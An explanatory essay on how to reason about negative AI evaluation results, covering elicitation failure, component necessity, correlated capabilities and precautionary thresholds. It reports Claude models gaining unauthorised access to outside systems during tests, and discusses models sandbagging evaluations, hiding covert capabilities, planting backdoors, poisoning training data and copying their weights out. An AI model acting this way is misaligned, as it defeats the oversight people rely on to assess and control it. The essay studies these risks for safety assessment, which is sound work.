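For a new leading model that everyone expected to have the component, the chance that it does might be 80% before testing instead of 30%. The same 100 failures, with the same 10% doubt about the set-up, would then leave that chance at about 30%, because an unexpected failure is more likely than an expected one to mean that something is wrong with the test.

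Sometimes background knowledge is enough to show that a model lacks a capability, without any attempts to elicit it. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* gives the trivial example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Its architecture and training data show that it can't process audio, so the quality of elicitation doesn't matter. For a leading model, the background knowledge is usually the trend set by earlier models, which is much weaker evidence.

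METR had to rely partly on such evidence in June 2026, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR (2026) reported that these tasks could not provide an upper bound on the model's capabilities, and that finding one by testing alone would require developing more hard tasks. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. The model made poor choices on an open-ended research task, and its results were consistent with the existing trend. METR's judgement may well be right, but a reader who doubts the trend has less reason to accept it.

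Someone has to make up the inputs to this calculation. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's argument about scheming declined to give likelihood ratios for this reason, and it is a good reason not to report 4.3% as if it had been measured. But a developer that calls a scenario negligible after 100 failures has already assumed that a failed set-up is improbable, and writing down a value for e lets others challenge that assumption.

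### Adding the doubt about necessity

The scenario could also happen without the component, if the necessity claim is false. Let S be the scenario and C the component, and let every probability take the test results into account. Either the component is present or it isn't, so:

P(S) = P(C) × P(S if C is present) + P(not C) × P(S if C is absent)

The second factor in the first term and the first factor in the second term can't exceed 1. Replacing both with 1 gives an upper bound:

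P(S) ≤ P(C) + P(S if C is absent)

The scenario's probability is thus at most the chance that the component is present plus the chance of the scenario occurring without it. If the first is 4.3% and the second is, say, 2%, the bound is 6.3%. If the developer can disregard only risks below 1%, the tests have not ruled the scenario out. Even perfect elicitation wouldn't be enough, because the 2% alone exceeds the limit.

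The bound is cautious because it assumes that a model with the component is certain to cause the harm. If such a model would cause the harm in only one case in ten, the two terms become 0.43% and 1.9%, and the estimate falls to about 2.3%. The developer would need evidence for the one-in-ten figure, which comes from the other components of the scenario.

A developer can decide what to do next by working out how much each possible investigation would change the answer if it found nothing alarming. The table compares three investigations, starting from 100 failures and a 10% chance of a failed set-up.

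| Next step, if it finds nothing alarming | Upper bound | Estimate if one case in ten leads to harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| 100 more attempts | 6.1% | 2.3% |
| Better elicitation, halving the chance of a failed set-up | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| A search for substitutes, halving the chance of the scenario without the component | 5.3% | 1.4% |

Making more attempts barely lowers either the upper bound on the risk or the estimate of it. Better elicitation lowers the upper bound most, but searching for substitutes lowers the estimate most, because most of the estimated risk comes from routes that don't need the component. A developer who looked only at the upper bound might spend months improving elicitation when the larger problem was the claim that the component was necessary.

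An investigation can also turn up something alarming, which raises the estimate. Its value depends on how far it could move the estimate in either direction, compared with the effort it takes. Searching for substitutes often takes little effort because a team can begin on paper, whereas better elicitation may require retraining the model.

### The argument in Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report has to deal with both kinds of doubt. It describes risks with words such as "low" and "very low" and gives no overall probability. Its section on misalignment covers models as they stood on July 15, chiefly Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. In the threat scenario, a model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, and this makes serious harm more likely later. Anthropic lists eight pathways:

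1. Holding back effort across safety research in general
2. Undermining particular pieces of safety research
3. Planting backdoors in code to help future misaligned models
4. Poisoning the training data of future models
5. Copying itself out and operating on its own
6. Running inside the company, persistently and without permission
7. Undermining research at other well-resourced AI developers
8. Undermining decisions in major governments

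Anthropic divides the total expected harm into three terms: harm from misalignment that arises naturally in training and acts through the eight pathways, harm from such misalignment by any other route, and harm from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose. The term for other routes corresponds to the chance of a scenario happening without the component, since the findings about the eight pathways don't limit it. Anthropic supports a low value for this term by claiming that its threat modelling is sufficient.

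Most of the argument concerns the eight pathways. Anthropic distinguishes known misalignment from misalignment it may have missed. It also distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which would appear across a broad range of inputs, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in particular circumstances.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim about the danger | Anthropic's claim about preventing the harm |
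|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely to succeed |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely to succeed |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely to succeed |

The claims about unknown misalignment depend heavily on the earlier premise that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to assess and control them. A long record without signs of misalignment is good evidence that there is little to find if the models can't hide it, but much weaker evidence if they can.

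A version of the earlier formula shows how much depends on this premise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of severe misalignment is 10% before any checks, and that the checks would miss it only 2% of the time in a model that can't hide it. If hiding is impossible, finding nothing reduces the 10% to 0.2%. If there is a 10% chance that a misaligned model could hide completely, finding nothing reduces it only to 1.3%, and if there is a 50% chance, only to 5.4%. The chance that the model can hide enters the formula in the same way as the chance that a test set-up failed.

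In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic acknowledges that if one claim in its report were false, many of the others would fail too. The agreement among these claims therefore adds less support than it seems to, because a single error could undermine them together.

Anthropic's evidence for the premise is that its models perform poorly on tests of their ability to reason opaquely, leave things out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions and be selective about when to act. Mowshowitz thinks the premise is probably true for now, but points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise these tests and fail them deliberately. More tests of the same kind would not remove that doubt.

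Experience with earlier models partly addresses this problem. If covert capabilities grow gradually, weaker models should show clumsy versions of them before any model can hide them well, and Anthropic can look for those. The August report lists among its limitations that this reasoning could fail if relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale, and that the models might have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise evaluations more often, than Anthropic believes.

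Mowshowitz objects more strongly to the claim that the threat modelling is sufficient, saying that Anthropic often identifies the clearest form of a danger, shows that this form is unlikely, and concludes that the danger is unlikely. That conclusion follows only if the clearest form is the only one, or at least accounts for most of the risk. Mowshowitz adds that the eight pathways are a poor sample of the surprises to come, because Anthropic designed its answers with those pathways in mind. They would be a better guide if somebody had listed them independently after the answers were designed. The threat scenario also excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code, so even a complete list of its pathways would leave out accidental harm.

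According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's claims together imply a very low risk, but Anthropic rated it "low" because of its uncertainty. This is a reasonable way to apply the two-doubt formula without numbers, because when the doubt about an argument is larger than the risk it implies, the doubt should determine the rating.

### A search that missed an incident

A negative finding depends on where people look, as events made public after the report's cutoff date illustrate. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic had found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the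 internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan left out another set of transcripts with internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

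This is much better evidence than the first scan, mainly because it covers many more kinds of transcript. Reading the original 141,000 more carefully could not have revealed an incident outside them. The four rediscoveries also test the search's sensitivity, but the sample is small. Even though the search found all four, the 95% upper bound on the share of such incidents it would miss is 53%. That figure is optimistic, because all four came from tests built by the same outside partner and may resemble one another more than they resemble an incident nobody has found.

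### METR's review

On October 20, METR published an outside assessment of the misalignment argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from these models' misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

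A catastrophe can be improbable even though Anthropic has not shown its models to be free of dangerous aims. A misaligned model that can't carry out a complicated plan is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through one. Anthropic supports its claim about context-dependent misalignment with a similar argument, that a model would have to get many things right and current models are not capable enough to do so.

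Jurkovic and colleagues also lacked confidence that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This affects how much the negative findings are worth. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that the methods would give reassuring results 99% of the time if it were low. If they would give reassuring results only 5% of the time when the risk was high, such results would reduce the chance of high risk from 20% to about 1%. If they would do so 60% of the time, the chance would fall only to about 13%.

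Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the conclusions did not change during its check. METR had access to more of the company's data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It also found catastrophic risk to be low, but thought the models might have crossed an early-warning threshold.

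METR had used another kind of negative evidence in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but worried that the model's awareness of being in a test had weakened the alignment assessment. It added that its confidence rested partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Public use involves far more attempts than any test, and under real conditions. However, it can reveal only harms that appear within those weeks, and a model waiting for a rare opportunity might do nothing unusual. Model 2 was for internal use only, so it had no such public record.

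Readers outside the company have less evidence than METR did. Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' safety claims are currently too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly, and that companies and outside investigators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. For a test like the one with 100 failures, that would mean publishing the number of attempts, how independent they were, and how often the same elicitation had missed an ability known to be there. A reader who thought the chance of a failed set-up was 30% rather than 10% could then redo the calculation and get about 12% instead of the developer's 4.3%.

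## Combining findings about several components

Most safety cases rely on tests of several components, and how to combine the results depends on how the threat scenario uses those components. If the scenario requires both component A and component B, a developer can rule it out by showing that either is absent. If A and B are substitutes, the scenario can happen with either one, so the developer has to show that both are absent.

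Suppose that after testing, each of two components still has an independent 10% chance of being present. If the scenario requires both, the chance that both are present is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If they are substitutes, so either one is enough, the chance that at least one is present is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. A developer who mistakes substitutes for joint requirements would therefore understate the risk by a factor of 19, even if both 10% estimates are correct.

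The mistake is just as easy to make in words. Earning money and breaking into computers are both ways to get computing power in the 30-day scenario, and an accomplice could make both unnecessary. A report that a model can do neither may wrongly suggest that the scenario faces two separate obstacles. Google DeepMind's argument about scheming had a similar weakness, since some routes to harm needed only stealth or only situational awareness.

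If two components each have a 10% chance of being present and nothing is known about how they are related, the chance that both are present could be anything from zero to 10%, and the chance that at least one is present could be anything from 10% to 20%. A developer who wants to claim a 1% chance that two necessary components are both present has to defend the assumption that they are independent.

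### Why components tend to appear together

That assumption is usually doubtful, because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in scores across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

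The link may be weakening as models specialise. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards. Four models are too few to establish a trend.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the common factor in benchmark scores. There may be one underlying ability that improves everything, or developers may be working separately on many unrelated abilities because customers want them all. In the second case, a developer has a better chance of holding back one dangerous capability while improving the rest. Benchmark scores look much the same either way, although Claude models are strong at acting as agents and relatively weak at mathematics, which is slight evidence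 for the second explanation.

These correlations describe differences among models, but a tester is uncertain about a single model. Epoch AI cautions that comparing models from different years inflates the correlations, because a recent model does better than a very old one on almost any test. Among models of similar strength, two capabilities may be only weakly related, or even opposed. For example, of Palisade's two small Qwen models, the one that was better at hacking was worse at replicating. The main danger for a tester is that a new model turns out to be much stronger than expected, which would make many components more likely at once.

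Test results can be correlated even when the capabilities being tested are not. Suppose a model has two necessary components, and each test has a 10% chance of missing its component because the set-up fails. If the set-ups fail independently, both tests miss 1% of the time. If both tests use the same scaffold and a fault in it makes both fail, they both miss 10% of the time, and the second negative result adds no evidence to the first.

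Engineers call such a shared feature a coupling factor. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, list the same software, staff, procedures and environment as examples, and recommend separation and diversity as defences. For AI evaluations, this would mean having different teams run the two tests with different scaffolds. These defences are harder to apply to sandbagging, because the model's tendency to underperform is present in both tests.

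### A common-cause calculation

K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in 1975 as a simple way to allow for shared causes. It divides a part's failure rate λ into an independent portion, (1 − β)λ, and a portion, βλ, from causes that disable every similar part at once. The same idea can apply to components of a threat scenario, with "present" in place of "failed".

In this example, two necessary components are each 10% likely to be present, and half of each one's probability comes from a shared cause, so β = 0.5.

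1. The shared cause has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and it brings both components.
2. In the other 95% of cases, each component appears independently with probability r. Its total probability has to be 0.1, so 0.05 + 0.95r = 0.1, which gives r = 0.0526.
3. The probability that both are present is 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.0526²) = 0.0526, or about 5%.

That is more than five times the 1% from assuming independence. The table extends the calculation to more components.

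| Components, each 10% likely | All present, if independent | All present, with the shared cause | At least one present, if independent | At least one present, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 19% | 14.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 27% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 41% | 28% |

When the scenario requires every component, adding more of them barely reduces the risk, because the shared cause supplies them all and keeps the risk at 5% or higher. When any one component is enough, the shared cause lowers the risk, because the components tend to be present in the same models. So if components tend to appear together, assuming they are independent underestimates the risk when all are required and overestimates it when any one is enough.

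Because the two components share a cause, a test result for one also changes the chance that the other is present. Finding the first component raises the chance of the second from 10% to 53%, and finding it absent lowers that chance to about 5%.

The value of β here is invented and high by engineering standards. Rausand and Lundteigen report that the checklist in one international safety standard gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors. Even the top of that range, β = 0.1, would raise the joint probability from 1% to 1.8%. A language model's capabilities come from the same training, so they may well have more in common than two sensors do.

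The model also assumes that a shared cause always brings every component, whereas greater general ability would only make each one more likely. Suppose an AI model has a 20% chance of being unexpectedly strong, and each component is 40% likely if it is and 2.5% likely if it isn't. Each component's overall probability is still 10%. Two components are both present 3.3% of the time. Five are all present 0.2% of the time, which is far below the 5% in the table but about 200 times the figure for independent components.

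### Carlsmith's six premises

The same problems arise on a larger scale when people estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of a series of conditions. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses this method to estimate the risk by 2070 from "APS" systems, which make and carry out plans, understand what they would gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer significant power. Each probability in the table is conditional on all the earlier premises being true.

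| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that would | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
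| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and called it unstable. It ranged from about 1% to 40% when he used low and high values for the premises. In May 2022 he revised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for each premise in the report. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, an interactive version of his argument, gives a median of 9.15% from outside reviewers' estimates. The reviewers differed widely, and a few were reluctant to accept his breakdown.

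Carlsmith's model is *conjunctive*, meaning that the catastrophe happens only if several conditions all hold. In a *disjunctive* model, any one of several conditions is enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* notes that both are simplifications, since a real disaster might happen if A and B are both true, or if C is true.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argues that multiplying the probabilities of successive stages tends to make almost anything look improbable. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. As Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing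 the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump about 75%.

Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy and attributes it to three errors:

- **Using the wrong probabilities.** The estimate for a late stage has to assume that every earlier stage has happened. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, and people tend not to adjust enough for a success they have only imagined.
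- **Overlooking other routes.** The outcome may be possible without every stage on the list.
- **Choosing middling probabilities.** People hesitate to give any stage a 95% chance, so a longer list produces a lower answer. Someone who wants a low answer can keep adding stages.

One surprising nomination doesn't show that a 2% forecast was unreasonable, because improbable things sometimes happen. The gap between 25% and 75% is better evidence that it was, because it concerns what Silver's figures implied after four stages.

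Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing dead people for later revival, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he had considered only one route because it was far more likely than the others. He also asked for more examples of the method's results before anyone called it a fallacy. Someone in the discussion that followed recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, used such breakdowns all the time.

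These replies are good answers to the claim that nobody should multiply the probabilities of stages, a method Yudkowsky says he has never used and doesn't recommend. But they don't show that any particular set of estimates is properly conditional. One commenter noted that Kaufman's figures gave about a 3% chance that freezing and storage would go well. If they did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become large and successful, that would also improve the chances of revival.

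### Whether catastrophe or survival needs more conditions

Nate Soares of MIRI applies this criticism to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, arguing that "reasonable uncertainty" about each of n steps pushes the answer towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Using both breakdowns himself, Soares estimated a 77% chance of catastrophe with three premises and 69% with six.

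Carlsmith had anticipated part of this objection and included a three-premise version in his report. Its probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% multiply to 4.6%, close to his original answer. If middling guesses fully explained that answer, shortening the list should have raised it considerably. But this isn't an independent check, because Carlsmith deliberately tried to keep the two sets of figures consistent.

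Carlsmith also restated the argument as a list of ways for humanity to avoid the catastrophe. Soares replied that this did not address his objection, because any one item on the list would be enough for survival. He wanted Carlsmith to consider an argument in which *survival* has several requirements. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). Multiplying these probabilities gives a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe.

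Carlsmith answered that this depends on whether survival requires all three. For example, humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a research community that was not very competent might still solve an easy problem. Such substitutes weaken Soares's necessity claims just as they would weaken a developer's.

*AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Soares, 2022) gives a longer list of things that must go right. The state of the world has to leave time for a safe deployment, researchers have to solve the technical problem of making AI safe, and the organisation that builds the AI has to recognise a real solution and act on it. Soares puts the chance of ruin above 90%. He acknowledges that the requirements are correlated, mainly through humanity's general competence, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of their individual probabilities. He adds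 that the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, however many requirements he lists. He also grants that some requirements can substitute for others.

The list leaves out an important premise, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. A commenter called titotal objected that Soares takes this almost for granted. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes a related claim that any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough for an AI to quickly outperform humans in science and engineering. This is a claim of sufficiency for each advantage, and it needs as much support as a claim of necessity. Even if one advantage were enough to outperform people at science, it might not be enough to defeat them.

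The same rules of probability apply whether an argument lists the requirements for catastrophe or for survival. If catastrophe requires A, B and C, then one of them being false is enough for survival. Carlsmith and Soares disagree about which conditions are necessary and how likely they are, and counting the items on each list can't settle that.

Carlsmith and Soares partly agree. Carlsmith accepts that his estimate is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises is false, but he doesn't think such cases account for most of the risk. Soares accepts that some arguments are conjunctive. Carlsmith's example is a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Carlsmith also told Soares that he was considering a higher probability for his fifth premise, because a world that had suffered a trillion dollars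 of damage might be much closer to losing control altogether. Raising that probability from 40% to 80% would double his overall estimate to about 10%.

### Estimating a chain of conditions

Multiplication itself is sound. For any three conditions:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B)

The product is the probability of the scenario by that one route. It is the probability of the whole scenario only if there are no other routes. Ignoring positive links between the conditions makes the product too low, and so does leaving out a route. Both errors make a scenario easier to rule out, so a developer should check for them before relying on a small product:

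1. Put the conditions in order, and estimate each one on the assumption that all the earlier ones hold.
2. Write down anything that would make several conditions more likely at once. Carlsmith recommends making such a factor a premise in its own right, while still allowing for cases where it is false.
3. Add the most plausible missing route, estimate its conditions afresh, and recompute.

Treating the components of the 30-day scenario as independent gave probabilities of 0.2 for getting the weights out, 0.622 for computing power and 0.5 for staying in operation, with a product of 6.2%. But a model that can copy its own weights past its developer's security is probably good at the later steps too. Suppose the last two probabilities are 0.85 and 0.7 for such a model. The product is then 0.2 × 0.85 × 0.7 = 0.119, or 11.9%, nearly double the estimate that assumed independence.

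A person could also leak the weights. If the probability of a leak is 0.05, a leak happens without the model copying itself in 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% of cases. The leaker probably has somewhere to run the copy, so the probability of having computing power might be 0.9. However, the model has not shown the same skill, so its chance of staying in operation might be only 0.45. This route adds 0.04 × 0.9 × 0.45 = 1.6%, for a total of 13.5%, more than twice the original estimate.

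If tests then establish that the model can't copy its weights, only the leak remains, with a probability of 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.45 = 2.0%. The earlier calculation, which treated the components as independent, left 1.6%. The new result is higher, even though the model is now less likely to stay in operation, because a person who leaks the weights can also supply the computers.

Blocking one route can increase another risk even if no opponent adapts. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that restricting advanced AI to governments and trusted organisations may reduce some risks while worsening concentration of power. A developer who adds a safeguard therefore has to re-estimate the risk from the remaining routes, rather than subtract the blocked route's risk from the old total.

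## Deciding what follows when the component is present

A threat scenario may never happen even if a necessary component is present, just as a car with fuel may still fail to start. Finding the component does make the scenario more probable, and the more surprising the finding, the larger the increase.

### How much a positive result raises the risk

Let S be the scenario and C a component that it requires. The probability of S given C is the probability that both occur, divided by the probability of C:

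P(S given C) = P(S and C) / P(C)

Since S never happens without C, every case of S is also a case of "S and C". The two have the same probability, so:

P(S given C) = P(S) / P(C)

Suppose the scenario has a 1% probability before testing, so it happens in 100 of 10,000 similar cases. The component is present in all 100, because the scenario requires it. If researchers thought the component was 80% likely, it is present in 8,000 cases, and finding it raises the scenario's probability to 100/8,000, or 1.25%. If they thought it was 5% likely, it is present in only 500 cases, and finding it raises the probability to 20%. Finding the component is weak evidence for the scenario if it was expected and strong evidence if it was not. Neither result proves that the scenario will happen, because even at 20% it does not happen in four out of five cases.

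Anyone who gives the scenario a probability of 1% and the component 5% before the test has already judged, perhaps without noticing, that 20% of systems with the component would lead to the harm. If 20% seems far too high once the component is found, the original 1% was too high as well.

The formula fails for a component that has substitutes, because some cases of S then happen without C. Bayes' rule gives the general version:

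P(S given C) = P(S) × P(C given S) / P(C)

If component C is necessary for scenario S, P(C given S) is 1, so P(S given C) is P(S) / P(C). For any other component, this short formula overstates the scenario's probability because it leaves out P(C given S), which is less than 1. In the original tree for the 30-day scenario, the top event had a probability of 6.2%, and unauthorised access to somebody else's computers had a probability of 10%. If tests found that access, the short formula would raise the scenario's probability to 62%. The correct figure is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, because the access guarantees only computing power, and the scenario still needs the weights (0.2) and a copy that stays in operation (0.5). The weights are necessary, so the short formula correctly gives the scenario's probability given the weights as 0.0622 / 0.2 = 31%.

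If the formula gives an answer above 100%, either the component isn't necessary or at least one of the two estimates is wrong. For example, someone who thinks the scenario is 10% likely and the component 5% likely would get 200%.

### Three verdicts

Test results can support three different verdicts on a scenario.

| Verdict | Evidence behind it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled out | A necessary component is absent, or the scenario is improbable enough to disregard | Unaided replication by models of early 2023, which failed even simplified tasks |
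| Not ruled out | The component is present, or the tests were inconclusive | Help with biological weapons from Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 |
| Shown to be dangerous | The system demonstrates that it could cause the harm or contribute substantially to it | Meta's July 2026 finding about Muse Spark 1.1 without safeguards |

"Not ruled out" describes the evidence, so it applies both to a model that has the component and to a model that nobody has tested properly. METR reached this verdict after testing Claude Mythos 5. It had chosen a minimal set of tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but the model solved some that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had solved.

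People summarising evidence can easily treat missing evidence as evidence of absence. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report used a staff survey to argue that Anthropic's models were not close to automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey summary had counted one missing answer as negative. A single answer matters in a small sample, and METR also criticised the survey's sample size.

Short labels create a similar problem. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists two thresholds, or critical capability levels (CCLs), for automating and accelerating AI research as "CCL not reached." A reader can't tell from the label alone whether the tests showed that the model was clearly below the threshold or merely failed to show that it was above.

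### Acting on the middle verdict

In principle, a developer could base its decisions directly on whether the risk is acceptable, without looking at capabilities. Other industries set numerical limits on risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of a US aviation rule that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. They consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable for such a rule. They recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to choose capability thresholds, and then base most decisions on the capabilities. Companies would therefore usually act because a model has a certain capability, which is one component of the scenario, and they need a rule for cases where they can't tell whether the model has it.

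Anthropic's policy in 2025 had an explicit rule for this. When the company first applied the rule, it explained that a model needed stricter protections if it had reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below one. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) records that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require the stricter ASL-3 standard, but that the company had begun preparing for that standard because it expected later models to come closer to the threshold.

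In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under that standard, with measures meant to make it harder to misuse the model for weapons of mass destruction or steal its weights. They included limits on outbound network traffic, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes the company calling its decision a "precautionary and provisional action", taken because it could not clearly rule the risk out. But Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told *TIME* that the model had advised novices on producing biological weapons more effectively than earlier models had.

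OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the product as having High biological and chemical capability. High is the lower of the two levels at which its policy requires action, and Critical is the other. A year later, releasing models under the High rating had become normal, and OpenAI applied it to all three GPT-5.6 models.

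Anthropic's approach has become less rule-like. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the most important commitments in the current policy are regular risk reports, a published roadmap of safety work, and points at which senior figures can veto a major advance. He reads the policy as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. But the policy allows earlier action than before in one respect, because its threshold for automated research is met if Anthropic observes *or expects* a sufficient acceleration. The company can therefore act on a forecast before any model has shown the capability.

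### What precaution costs

The main argument for acting on "not ruled out" is that the two possible errors are unequal. Unnecessary safeguards cost money and annoy users, but a missing safeguard could cost lives. Suppose a scenario would do $10 billion of damage, and a safeguard costing $20 million would prevent it half the time. The safeguard is worth its cost if the scenario's probability is above 0.4%:

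$20 million / (0.5 × $10 billion) = 0.004

Both of the earlier results, 1.25% and 20%, are above that line, as was the 1% estimate before any test. If the safeguard cost $200 million, the line would be at 4%, and only the 20% result would justify it. A developer can therefore decide on a cheap measure without settling whether a model is dangerous, but it needs a better estimate of the risk before adopting an expensive one.

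Another reason for precaution is that safeguards take months to build, and a developer that waits for proof of danger may not get it until an attack happens. The developer also usually chooses the test and profits from the release, so letting it treat doubtful results as safe would reward it for testing badly.

Critics of precaution can point to false alarms. Suppose two models in a hundred are dangerous, and a test flags both of them along with a fifth of the other 98. The developer then restricts about 22 models, of which only two needed it. If each restriction costs $20 million, the total is over $430 million. The restricted models also refuse to answer some researchers' legitimate questions. Precaution can delay access too. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, an issue of an AI safety newsletter, report that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because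 the US government wanted time to assess its capabilities. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over concerns about their cyber capabilities. Such restrictions shut out some defenders who would have used the models to find and fix flaws.

When nearly every leading model has a component, the verdict "not ruled out" applies to nearly all of them and no longer helps anyone decide which model needs more attention. Koessler and colleagues also warn about companies locking in safety measures before they understand the risk.

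These objections are strongest against measures that are expensive or hard to undo, such as withholding a model indefinitely. They are much weaker against a filter that blocks a narrow set of questions and can be relaxed later by the developer. Anthropic's word "provisional" matters here only if someone has said what evidence would end the measure.

### A threshold possibly crossed, and a low risk

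In the case of automated AI research, a component was plausibly present and outside reviewers still judged the risk of catastrophe to be low. The worry is that AI might speed up its own development faster than people can oversee it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold in Anthropic's policy can be met either by a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The doubling counts only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

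The second way matters because full automation was never a necessary condition of the danger. METR made this point in its May review of the February report. Anthropic had argued mainly that its models could not fully automate research, and METR replied that a large acceleration short of full automation could also contribute to the threat. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

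Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two in the public version of its August report. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic also wrote privately that the true factor could plausibly exceed two, although it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR concluded in its November review that the models of July 15 had plausibly crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

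A threshold can be both "plausibly crossed" and "probably not crossed". If the estimate of 1.97 had a hypothetical standard error of 0.2, the chance that the true factor was at least two would be about 44%, which is less than even but far too high to dismiss.

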